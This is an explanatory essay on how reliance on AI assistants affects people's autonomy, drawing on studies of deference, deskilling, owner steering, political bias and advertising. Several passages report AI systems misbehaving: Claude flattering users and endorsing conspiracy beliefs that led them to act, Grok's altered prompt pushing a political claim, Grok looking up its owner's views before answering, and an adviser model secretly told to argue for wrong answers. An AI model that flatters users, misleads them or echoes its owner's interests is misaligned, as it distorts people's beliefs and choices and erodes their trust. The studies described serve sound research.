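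Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) observe in *Autonomy by Design* that AI systems, unlike other complicated instruments, seldom give recognisable signs of failure. Radiologists, for example, can see when a patient hasn't held their breath during a scan, and they know that the image will be inaccurate. Users of AI systems, by contrast, have to rely on general claims about how reliable the systems are. If an assistant was right 95 per cent of the time in testing, it is reasonable to defer to it on similar questions, but that figure is much weaker evidence that it is right about an unusual one.

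A reliable answer may also leave her without understanding. She could correctly believe that a rail strike is about staffing and still be unable to say whether the union has a good case. This hardly matters when she is checking a train timetable, but it does when she is deciding how to vote. Hila fears that when many people settle for correct answers, fewer of them will be capable of the understanding that professional and civic life depends on. Zagzebski, who defends taking even moral beliefs on authority, grants that an authority's testimony can't give someone moral understanding, though other people can help them reach it.

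### What an owner can do with reasonable trust

So far the assistant's errors have been accidents. Now suppose its owner falsifies 2 per cent of its answers and leaves the rest as accurate as before. Its accuracy falls to 0.98 × 0.95 = 93.1 per cent. In disagreements with Ruth, it is right with probability

(0.931 × 0.30) ÷ (0.931 × 0.30 + 0.069 × 0.70) = 0.2793 ÷ 0.3276 = 85 per cent.

Ruth should still defer to the assistant, going by her overall results. She would do better alone only if the owner falsified more than about 26 per cent of the answers, which would bring the assistant's accuracy below her own 70 per cent. She is also unlikely to notice the falsification, because it raises the number of questions on which she and the assistant disagree only from 320 to about 328 in every 1,000.

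On the falsified questions, however, Ruth is wrong every time she defers, although her own judgement would have been right on 70 per cent of them. She believes what the owner wants her to believe on the questions it cares about, and the other 98 per cent of answers give her good reason to keep trusting the assistant. Pre-emption makes it easier for the owner to influence her. A review of Zagzebski's book *Epistemic Authority* explains that if an authority had believed the opposite, there would have been equal reason to believe the opposite. Anyone who can change the assistant's answer can therefore also change what Ruth has reason to believe.

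A person who disagrees with an authority can also suspend judgement, as the philosopher Arnon Keren points out in an objection that Zagzebski discusses. The table compares four policies when the owner falsifies 2 per cent of answers. The second policy again assumes that Ruth is sure of one answer in five and right on 99 per cent of those.

| Ruth's policy | Right | Wrong | No view | Wrong on falsified questions |
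|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the assistant | 93.1% | 6.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Follow it unless she is sure it is wrong | 94.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 80% |
| Suspend judgement when they disagree | 65.2% | 2.1% | 32.8% | 30% |
| Rely on her own judgement | 70% | 30% | 0% | 30% |

Suspending judgement protects Ruth well, but it leaves her with no view on a third of her questions. Zagzebski replies to Keren that how often someone should suspend judgement depends on how much they mind being wrong compared with missing a truth. The policy also works only if Ruth makes up her mind before she reads the assistant's answer, because if she gets used to asking first, she will have no view of her own for the answer to conflict with.

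An easier protection follows from Hardwig's advice about motives. Suppose all the falsified answers fall within the 4 per cent of questions in which the owner has a stake. The assistant is right on only 47.5 per cent of those questions, less often than Ruth. If she uses her own judgement there and follows the assistant elsewhere, she is right on 94 per cent of all questions, compared with 93.1 per cent if she always follows it. If the owner turns out to be honest, her caution lowers her accuracy by one percentage point. But Ruth may not know where the owner's interests lie. She can guess that a company might favour its own products, but not that a washing-machine maker has secretly paid to be recommended.

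These figures are simplified. Nobody is equally accurate on every subject, and Ruth surely knows more about her pupils than any assistant does. The assistant's errors aren't fully independent of hers either, since models learn from human writing and can pick up the same misconceptions. But none of this changes the main point, that a source can deserve trust on average while misleading people on a few chosen questions.

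### Haven't people always depended on others?

People relied on doctors, encyclopaedias and newspapers long before AI assistants existed, and those sources had interests too. Drug companies have paid doctors, and newspaper owners have slanted the news. If people kept their autonomy then, it is fair to ask why an assistant should threaten it.

Relying on older sources was tolerable partly because people could turn to a rival one. As Hardwig says, a person who checks one expert by asking another still depends on experts, but in a more refined way. People can likewise check an assistant's answer with another assistant or a doctor. Asking only other assistants protects them less, because models from different companies share many of their errors.

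Professional duties also helped. A doctor owes her patient care, and a medical board can end her career if she takes money to give bad advice. Editors and reporters have professional codes, though weaker ones. A general AI assistant has no licence that a board could withdraw. Its owner may publish principles for how it should treat users, but these are largely company policy, which the owner can rewrite.

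Assistants do best at giving reasons. Ruth's doctor may have only ten minutes for her, and an encyclopaedia can't answer a follow-up question. An assistant can explain each step and link to its sources. But it can also argue fluently for a false answer, so its explanation protects Ruth only as far as she can check it against something outside the conversation. If she opens the link, a medical trial is more useful to her than a long, plausible explanation of the physiology.

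Contesting an AI's answer is harder than it looks. If Ruth objects, the assistant may well change its answer, but this may be sycophancy, and the next person who asks won't see the correction. When a newspaper prints a correction, all its readers can see it. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) notes that when older institutions settle what a disputed term means, they usually follow recognisable procedures, and people can appeal or turn to a rival authority. In 2023, a school district in Iowa had to remove library books that depicted "sex acts", and used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue instead of reviewing every book by hand. Parents can complain to a district about such a decision, but officials who relied on ChatGPT's answer may be no better able to defend it than Lackey's cancer specialist was to explain the diagnosis.

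The comparison with older authorities is a good argument against the idea that dependence is wrong in itself, but it gives little reason to think that depending on assistants will be as safe as depending on doctors was. Doctors were safe to rely on because of the arrangements around them, and most of those don't yet exist for assistants.

### Reliance that leaves autonomy intact

Zagzebski argues that believing on authority is compatible with governing oneself, and can even follow from it, because a self-governing person will notice when someone else is better placed to find the truth. Buijsman and colleagues add that losing an ability doesn't always matter. A programmer who can no longer write code unaided may be no worse off if she writes better code with help. They worry much more about people losing the ability to make decisions or losing control of their values.

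Whether Ruth's reliance is harmless depends first on where her trust comes from. She needs evidence of the assistant's accuracy that doesn't come from the assistant, such as independent tests or questions whose answers she later learned for herself. Lackey observes that a person raised in a closed community can reflect conscientiously on its teachings and still accept them, because the community supplied the beliefs she judges them by. An assistant that had supplied most of Ruth's beliefs on a subject would pass her scrutiny just as easily.

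Ruth should also trust the AI only on the kinds of question for which she has this evidence, and least where its owner has something to gain. Nguyen warns that software can change without its users knowing, so a good record from last year is not enough. Since Ruth can't test every new version herself, someone independent of the owner has to do it and publish the results.

She must also be able to stop relying on the assistant. She needn't be able to diagnose her own numb fingers, but she must know enough to recognise when an answer needs a second opinion, and have somewhere else to get one. If she has forgotten how to judge a news story, or no longer has a doctor to ask, she can't refuse the assistant's help even when she has good reason to.

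Finally, her aims should remain her own. If Ruth wants a cheap washing machine that will last, an assistant can help her find one without deciding for her what she should want from it. The quarrel with her sister is different. The assistant has heard only one side, so its record on factual questions is weak evidence of how well it will judge the quarrel. Ruth also has to decide how much being right matters to her compared with being on good terms with her sister. The assistant can help her think about this, but if she simply adopts its answer, she has let it choose what she cares about.

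## How much judgement do people already hand over to AI?

Some people ask an AI assistant whether their partner is manipulative, accept its verdict and end the relationship. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often people defer to an assistant in this way, using 1.5 million conversations that the public had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors, including the lead author, worked at Anthropic, which owns Claude.

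### What the researchers looked for

The study calls people disempowered in a situation to the extent that they have false beliefs about it, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Suppose a resident has to decide whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It could describe the forest accurately but pressure her to put economic needs above nature, when she would normally do the opposite. Or it could draft a public comment that misstates her position, which she might submit anyway because she is short of time.

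The researchers could seldom tell from transcripts what users valued or what they did afterwards, so they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They compare this to a doctor's potential to disempower a patient, which comes from controlling which medicines she can get and shaping how she understands her illness. Whether the doctor does disempower her depends on whether he acts in what she considers her own interest. The study has three measures of potential, each with four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe.

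| Potential to distort | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI supports a doubtful belief or fails to challenge a misperception | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information |
| Value judgements | The user regularly asks the AI what is right or wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI |
| Actions | The user regularly hands over significant but isolated decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

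The researchers also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make disempowerment more likely. These are treating the AI as an authority above oneself, being emotionally attached to it, relying on it to get through the day, and being vulnerable, for example because of a bereavement or a mental health crisis. Conversations in which these factors were stronger generally had more potential for disempowerment and more signs that it had actually happened.

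Claude Haiku 4.5, a small AI model, first removed conversations that had little to do with the question, such as purely technical ones, and those in which users had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest and looked for signs of actual disempowerment in those it had rated moderate or severe. It also summarized what the user and the assistant had done. The researchers grouped these summaries by similarity to study common patterns without reading private conversations.

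Over 95 per cent of Opus's ratings on a test set were within one level of the human ratings. This is a generous standard on a scale with only four levels, because a case that humans rated moderate and Opus rated severe would still count as agreement. Opus was also judging models from its own company, which tend to share errors, so it may have missed faults in answers it would have given itself.

### How often it happens

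Opus found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements and actions was rarer, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. A small percentage can still be a large number of people. If an assistant has 100 million conversations a day, the same rate gives

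100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000

conversations a day with severe potential for distorted beliefs. This is only an illustration, since another company's model may behave differently and attract different users.

Moderate cases are much more common, especially in conversations about personal matters. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, as did about 5 per cent of those on health and on society and culture. The rate was below 1 per cent for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all conversations and so keeps the overall average low. Ruth's question about the quarrel with her sister falls in the riskiest category, but more than nine in ten conversations in that category had only mild potential or none.

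Signs of actual distortion were rarer. The researchers detected distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, distorted actions in 0.018 per cent, and no distorted value judgements. Some users adopted conspiracy theories that Claude supported, then ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of them. Most of these users kept believing the theories. Others sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then came back to say things like "it wasn't me".

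Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, because they could detect harm only if the user revealed it in the same conversation. Someone who regrets a message may never tell the assistant. But rates this low are sensitive to false alarms. If Opus wrongly flagged signs of distorted action in one in 5,000 harmless conversations, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.02 per cent, more than the study found. The researchers warn against treating their figures as precise.

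The patterns in these conversations are more informative than the exact rates. Claude distorted beliefs much more often by agreeing too readily with what users already thought than by inventing facts, which it seldom did. The most common subject was what someone else was thinking or feeling. Users also willingly handed judgements over to Claude, and it accepted them. In conversations that could distort their value judgements, nearly all users asked for a moral verdict, and few argued with it. In those that could distort their actions, users often asked for the exact words to send and replied with something like "perfect".

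However, the study does not measure ordinary deference. If Ruth buys the washing machine that her assistant recommends, Opus would probably rate the conversation "none", because the decision is minor. The researchers say that deferring to someone is not in itself disempowering. The low rates they report are therefore compatible with people accepting most of an assistant's answers without checking them.

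### Is it becoming more common?

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers studied the trend in over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. Signs of actual disempowerment also became more common that summer, then less common towards the end of the year.

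The rise began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the rate climbed over several months instead of jumping at the release, which suggests the new models were not the whole explanation. Users were also discussing more personal subjects, but the rate rose within those subjects too. Users may have become more comfortable confiding in Claude. Or the people who leave ratings may have changed. As models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer users give a thumbs down for them, so personal conversations become a larger share of rated conversations. The researchers could not separate these explanations, so the trend is weak evidence that people in general are handing over more judgement than before.

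In the same ratings, users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to the average conversation, on all three measures. The same was true of conversations in which users had actually come to believe something false. Conversations with signs of distorted actions were rated worse than average, probably because many of those users already regretted what they had done. A company that relies on these ratings would therefore learn about some of the harm that users notice, but the ratings would count in favour of an assistant that misled people without their noticing.

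Users might have preferred a more careful answer, but they were never shown one. To find out what training rewards, the researchers tested a preference model, which predicts which answers people will prefer and helps to guide post-training. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited Claude to take over a judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. It selected answers in which Claude took over the judgement about as often as random choice would have. On these prompts, then, Anthropic's preference model neither encouraged Claude to take judgements away from users nor discouraged it from doing so.

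All of these results come from one company's product. The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they could not see whether a user who asked for one script in March was asking for ten a day by December. They have published their rating instructions, which other companies could use to produce comparable figures.

### Do people stop trusting an assistant that is wrong?

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments testing whether people adjust their trust to an assistant's accuracy.

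Participants first answered 30 questions about science, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and said how confident they were. They got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The adviser was a language model with secret instructions to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, it always argued for the correct answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. If people learn from experience, those with the unreliable adviser should have been much less willing to change their minds on the fifth question.

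They were less willing only if they had been told the correct answer after each conversation. The table gives the percentage of participants who adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question.

| Fifth question | Told the correct answers? | Adviser right four times | Adviser wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One they were unsure about (experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One they were unsure about (experiment 2) | No | 90% | 89% |
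| The one they were most confidently right about (experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| The one they were most confidently right about (experiment 3) | No | 38% | 48% |

The 61 per cent in the first row looks worse than it is. Those participants were so unsure of their answers that about 40 per cent might have switched by chance. The third experiment is the harder test, because participants were on average 95 per cent confident in an answer that was in fact correct, and the adviser always argued for the wrong one. Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times still talked nearly half of them out of it. (The difference between 38 and 48 per cent was not statistically significant, so a bad record didn't make the adviser more convincing.)

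People seem to trust an AI from the start and to lose that trust only when they learn of its mistakes. In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either an AI or another participant with the same task. When people disagreed with their adviser on the first question, they adopted the AI's answer 83 per cent of the time and the human's 50 per cent. The human advisers often knew no more than the people they advised, so this result doesn't show that people would trust an AI over an expert.

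Noticing an error was not enough to change how people treated the adviser. In the experiments without feedback, participants were better at resisting false answers on some early questions, where they were confident, but they trusted the adviser just as much on the last one. Even those who had learned of its errors sometimes still followed its advice. In the first experiment, participants rated the adviser that was always wrong 2.5 out of 7 for reliability on average, yet 61 per cent had just taken its advice. They also rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely reasons for its wrong answers. An owner who slanted an assistant's answers could therefore expect many users to attribute the slant to ordinary mistakes.

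The setting probably made people easier to sway than they would be on a question that mattered to them. They earned nothing for correct answers, most were students at one American university, and the experiment lasted a single session. Real assistants are also right far more often than the unreliable adviser, so it may have been sensible to start with a good deal of trust. But much of an assistant's advice, like an unnecessary car repair, never gives people the feedback they would need to revise that trust.

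### Do people lose skills they hand over?

People who stop exercising their judgement may also become worse at it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths, sometimes with an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the study compared colonoscopies the doctors did without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before the introduction and 22.4 per cent of 648 after it. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients.

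*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the objections to this study. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect how many growths (adenomas) there are to find, and the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The average number of adenomas found per procedure also did not fall significantly, although one would expect it to if the doctors had become less skilled.

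A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 per cent of procedures before they had AI, 26.7 per cent while they used it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved while they had AI, but their results afterwards did not differ significantly from those at the start.

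The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured how they did without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once a doctor goes back to working without AI. But AI had not helped the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they may never have relied on it much. Some of the less experienced doctors also did very few procedures in the last phase, which makes a modest change in their skill hard to detect.

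The evidence that students learn less is stronger, partly because there is much more of it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) uses ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, to compare word problems, which students can paste into an assistant, with graph problems, which they have to solve by moving things on the screen. In the 11 quarters after the release of ChatGPT, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27 per cent relative to graph problems. It fell by 31 per cent among high-school students, but did not detectably change among ten- and eleven-year-olds, who are less likely to use assistants on their own. College students did not speed up in assessments supervised in person.

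College students also seem to have remembered less. On supervised tests, their odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems, so a student who would once have had a 70 per cent chance would now have about 64 per cent. On unsupervised tests, the same odds rose by 85 per cent, and anyone who saw only those results would have thought students were learning more. The researchers did not see whether a given student used AI, and the drop on supervised tests could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 44 per cent. Still, it is hard to think of another cause that would make students faster and more accurate only on problems they could paste into an assistant, and only when unsupervised.

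Experiments suggest that the effect depends on how people use the AI. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people fraction problems to solve, some with an AI assistant that was later removed without warning. In the second of three experiments, with 585 people, those who had used the assistant solved 71 per cent of the last three problems, compared with 77 per cent for those who had worked alone. Most of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and these people solved 65 per cent, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent. People chose how to use the assistant, so the ones who asked for answers may have been less interested in the task, although the two groups had done about equally well on a test beforehand.

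Students can also learn more with AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), 211 undergraduates had a fixed amount of time to study a technical topic and write an essay about it. On a test without AI a week later, those who had been free to use it scored 3.9 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 50 per cent. AI apparently shortened studying for the students on ALEKS, but it could not do so here because the time was fixed. AI may therefore improve learning when students use the time it saves to understand the subject, and reduce learning when they just finish sooner.

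### A year with AI in a cancer clinic

Most of these studies last minutes or weeks, or don't observe people up close. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) followed 42 people for a year at a North American hospital system that had introduced AI for planning radiation treatment. The AI drafts a plan for how much radiation each part of the body should receive, and specialists review and adjust it. The researchers held interviews and workshops, and in 52 sessions they watched staff work and had them think aloud.

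Planning became 15 per cent faster and the plans slightly better. But one specialist, who used to draw up three or four possible plans by hand, now often stopped after one or two because the AI's version looked good enough. A senior doctor said his intuition was "rusting": he used to sense at once when something was off in a complex plan, but now did so less often. By the ninth month, at least three of the specialists who draw up plans said they had become slower and less skilled at doing so by hand. When the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan without AI, they took longer than they used to.

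The study cannot establish how much skill the specialists lost, because nobody had timed them before the AI arrived and there was no comparison group. But it does explain why a hospital might not notice such a loss. The managers were measuring speed and the quality of the finished plans, and both had improved. Those figures would have reflected the specialists' own skill only if the AI had failed.

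### When does losing a skill mean losing autonomy?

Sharma and colleagues describe someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. She still knows where she is and can go where she likes, so they don't consider her disempowered. In their view, losing a skill is disempowering only if people need it to see the world accurately, to sense what matters to them, or to act on their values.

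By this test, a specialist who takes longer to draw up a radiation plan by hand has not lost any autonomy, though her patients may suffer if the system breaks down. One physicist in the study by Ehsan and colleagues said that the AI's suggestions had all started to look right to him, even when they weren't perfect. This is more serious, because he was losing the ability to tell a good plan from a poor one, and without it he could not really judge the plans he approved.

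An assistant can weaken people's ability to work out for themselves what is true. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with an AI helped people recognise false content at the time, but that they became worse at recognising it on their own. Their ability to recognise real content did not change. They had accepted the AI's conclusions without learning how to reach them. People who do this are less able to notice if the assistant is wrong or its owner has slanted its answers.

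The comparison with satellite navigation also depends on the user picking the destination and noticing if she ends up somewhere else. This is true of driving, but much less true of asking an assistant who is to blame for a quarrel. If Ruth lets the assistant write all her messages to her sister, she may lose the habit of working out what she wants to say, and she would have no obvious sign that the messages had stopped expressing what she meant.

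Some of the cancer specialists found ways to keep using their own judgement. One made at least one plan a week without the AI. Another ran a weekly bet in which the colleague who came closest to predicting the AI's plan won a coffee. To make a prediction, they had to decide what a good plan would look like before seeing the AI's.

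## How can an owner shape what an assistant says, and has it happened?

People who accept an assistant's answers without checking them are also trusting its owner. An owner can influence the answers in at least seven ways, which differ in how quickly they work, how many people they reach and how much an outsider can find out. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Means | Time to take effect | Whom it reaches | What an outsider can detect |
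|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Months | Everyone who uses the model | Very little, unless the owner publishes the data |
| Post-training | Days to weeks | Everyone who uses the model | A change in the answers, but not the reason for it |
| System prompt | Minutes | Everyone who uses that product | The text, if the owner publishes it or users extract it |
| Choice and ranking of web sources | Minutes to hours | Everyone whose question triggers a search | The pages cited, but not those left out |
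| Memory of the user | Minutes | Each user differently | Almost nothing from a new test account |
| Paid placement | Minutes | Users of versions with ads | Labelled ads; hidden favours only through repeated tests |
| Refusals | Minutes with a filter, weeks with training | Everyone who uses the product | Open refusals easily, omissions with difficulty |

Choosing training data is the least precise of these methods. An owner can leave out certain websites or have the model learn from some texts many times, but it must train a new model to see the effect. *Friend or Foe?* (2026), a study of open-weight models and Russian disinformation, cites evidence that models' political leanings vary with the culture, politics and language of their training text. So even an owner with no political aims gives its model some leaning by choosing what text to collect.

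Post-training gives an owner more precise control. The owner can revise its written principles, example answers or instructions to raters to change how a model discusses abortion without changing its advice on numb fingers. Post-training can still have effects the owner didn't expect. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users.

One employee with access to the system prompt can quickly change a whole product's answers. Some owners publish their prompts, but readers have to trust that the published text is the one in use. An owner can change how the assistant's search ranks sources almost as quickly. Ruth can open the pages that her assistant cites on the rail strike, but she can't see that the owner moved a newspaper sympathetic to the union from third to thirtieth in the search results.

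Memory is the hardest to inspect, because a tester with a new account would not see how it changes the assistant's answers. For example, if an assistant has noted that Ruth is short of money, it might suggest a cheaper washing machine or steer her towards a loan.

Small slants are also hard to detect because answers vary anyway. Suppose an owner secretly raises the share of answers that recommend one brand of washing machine from 50 to 55 per cent. A tester who accepts the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, and wants an 80 per cent chance of catching the change, needs about

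(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.05² = 1,560

answers from before the change and as many from after it. If the owner had raised the share to 70 per cent, 90 of each would do. A newspaper or a consumer group could manage either test, but Ruth, who buys a washing machine once in ten years, could not.

### What happened with Grok

On 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of the version of Grok that replies to posts on X, Elon Musk's social network. For a few hours, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. According to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), when a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok provided them and then talked at length about attacks on white farmers.

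xAI said that the change was unauthorised, that it directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that it broke the company's own policies. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as IT-Online reported. It also admitted that someone had got round its review of prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) points out that xAI had explained an incident in February the same way. On that occasion, the prompt had included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

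According to xAI, someone steered Grok deliberately but against the company's wishes. Musk had made similar claims about South Africa, though no public evidence shows that he ordered the change. People noticed the change within hours because it was so clumsy. It might have lasted much longer if Grok had discussed these claims only with users who asked about South Africa.

The second case began when xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. In *Grok*, Willison (2025), a programmer, describes asking it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Before answering, Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. Willison granted that this was an obvious trick question, but he got the result on his first attempt. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that other users saw the same behaviour on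 abortion and US immigration, although Grok had no official instruction to follow Musk's opinions.

xAI's explanation, which Willison (2025) quoted on 15 July, was that Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own. Knowing that xAI had made it, it then looked up what the company or Musk had said, so as to agree with them. xAI adjusted the prompt and said that a fix to the model itself would follow.

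If this is right, Musk's views reached users by accident, without anyone telling Grok to repeat them. An owner with well-known opinions may therefore have to take active steps to keep them out of its assistant. Musk is also open about wanting Grok to have a particular character. *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025), an Associated Press report in The Star, describes his deliberate efforts to make Grok challenge what he considers the technology industry's "woke" orthodoxy on race, gender and politics.

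Grokipedia is part of the same effort. xAI launched this online encyclopaedia, which Grok writes, on 27 October 2025, and Musk presented it as a replacement for Wikipedia, which he considers biased to the left. Many of its first articles closely followed Wikipedia's, but others differed noticeably on politics. Readers can suggest corrections, which Grok accepts or rejects. Publishing an encyclopaedia with a point of view is an ordinary editorial choice. Anyone can compare an article with Wikipedia's, but this is harder when the text appears elsewhere, such as in another assistant's answers. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that ChatGPT had cited Grokipedia in answers to several of its test questions. An owner may therefore influence users of a rival's assistant by publishing a lot of text that search programs can find.

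### Cases at other companies

No other large owner has had such a well-documented series of incidents, but accidents have happened elsewhere. In February 2024 Google's Gemini drew racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War, and Google stopped it from generating pictures of people. Google had made an editorial choice to show a range of people in pictures of, say, football players, but carried it out badly. The company explained that its tuning had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong, and that the model had also become more cautious than intended and refused some harmless requests.

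When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left on debated subjects and that it was working to remove this bias from its own. People could disagree about whether this is steering or correction, and settling the question would require measuring which way models lean and agreeing on where the middle is.

### Which way do the models lean?

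*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six models from five owners on the Political Compass Test, a set of 62 statements to agree or disagree with. On a scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right), all six models scored on the left. DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored −1.23, two OpenAI models and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between −1.10 and −1.18, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored −0.42. Llama was closest to the middle, as one would expect if Meta's effort had worked, but the test can't show that the effort was the cause.

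The paper also compared the models' answers with those of American voters on 1,540 survey questions. Each model was closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 57 to 63 per cent of the questions. On the 293 questions that most divided the parties, the figure was 75 to 82 per cent.

The assistants' common lean probably comes from training text and methods the companies share, since one Chinese company and four American ones are unlikely to have conspired to produce it. The test also left out Grok, whose owner has spoken most openly about changing an assistant's politics.

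The scores are less reliable than they look because the models' answers depended on who seemed to be asking. When the question appeared to come from a conservative, their answers moved right about eight times as far as they moved left for a progressive. Models that initially leaned further left also moved further right, with a correlation of 0.80. With only six models, that correlation falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and a model far to the left has more room to move right. The paper concludes that models adapt to their audience, and that an ordinary test partly measures what they infer about the tester. A conservative user may therefore see answers quite different from those the audits report.

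*Friend or Foe?* cites work by Röttger and colleagues, who found that models gave substantively different answers when they did not have to pick from fixed options, and that rephrasing a question could also change the answer. Few people ask an assistant to rate its agreement with a slogan on a four-point scale, so these tests are weak evidence of how it would summarise a rail strike.

Chen and Elderson Nosti (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, have models predict votes on motions that parliaments have already voted on, then compare the results with how each party voted. They then use positions from a survey of political experts to place each model on the same map as the parties. This shows which parties a model most resembles, and readers can dispute the comparison motion by motion.

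There is no single standard for what makes a model neutral. One standard puts the middle halfway between the main parties, but the parties differ between countries and move over time. Another requires a model to treat mirrored requests alike, for example by writing equally good speeches for a railway and for its union. A third requires only accuracy. These standards conflict, so an owner has to pick one, and a model that meets it will look biased by another. *Friend or Foe?* mentions research that found skews in models' answers on health and climate, but where the evidence strongly favours one side, an accurate answer will look skewed to anyone who measures its distance from the middle of public opinion.

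### How advertising entered assistants

Commercial influence over what assistants say became a pressing question in 2026, when OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT. The ads started on 9 February for logged-in American adults on the Free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan (OpenAI, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). By 21 October, OpenAI was selling ads in 89 countries, and over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

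Agencies, technology partners and OpenAI's own staff sell the ads. Since May, small businesses have also been able to buy them directly through Ads Manager. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* describes the sale as a relevance-weighted second-price auction. In the usual form of such an auction, the seller multiplies each bid by a relevance score. If one shop bids $5 a click with a relevance of 0.4, and another bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8, they score 2.0 and 2.4. The second shop wins and pays only enough to match its rival's score, 2.0 ÷ 0.8 = $2.50 a click. Relevance depends on the conversation and, where the user's settings allow it, on past chats, so what Ruth says she wants from a washing machine helps determine which ad she sees.

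OpenAI promises that ads do not influence answers, that it labels them and sets them apart, and that advertisers never see conversations. When it launched ads, it also ruled out placing them near discussions of health, mental health or politics. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how the separation works. One language model reads the conversation and suggests ads, an auction program chooses among them and sets the price, and ChatGPT places the winning ad below the reply. All of this runs on services, models and code separate from those that write the answer.

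*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compares the different choices other owners have made. Google may put ads above, below or, in some countries, inside its AI Overviews, and selects them with its existing auctions. Microsoft shows ads separately from the unpaid response. Anthropic says that Claude will carry no ads, that advertisers will not influence its answers, and that those answers will not include unrequested product placements.

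OpenAI's design makes it hard for an advertiser to buy a place in a particular answer, but it does less about the slower pressure on the company to raise ad revenue. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims for $2.5 billion of ad revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year on 31 August. If the rate had never been higher, ads had earned at most about $0.55 billion by then, and OpenAI would need a rate of nearly $6 billion a year for the remaining four months to meet its 2026 goal. Being that far behind gives OpenAI a reason to look for ads that people notice more.

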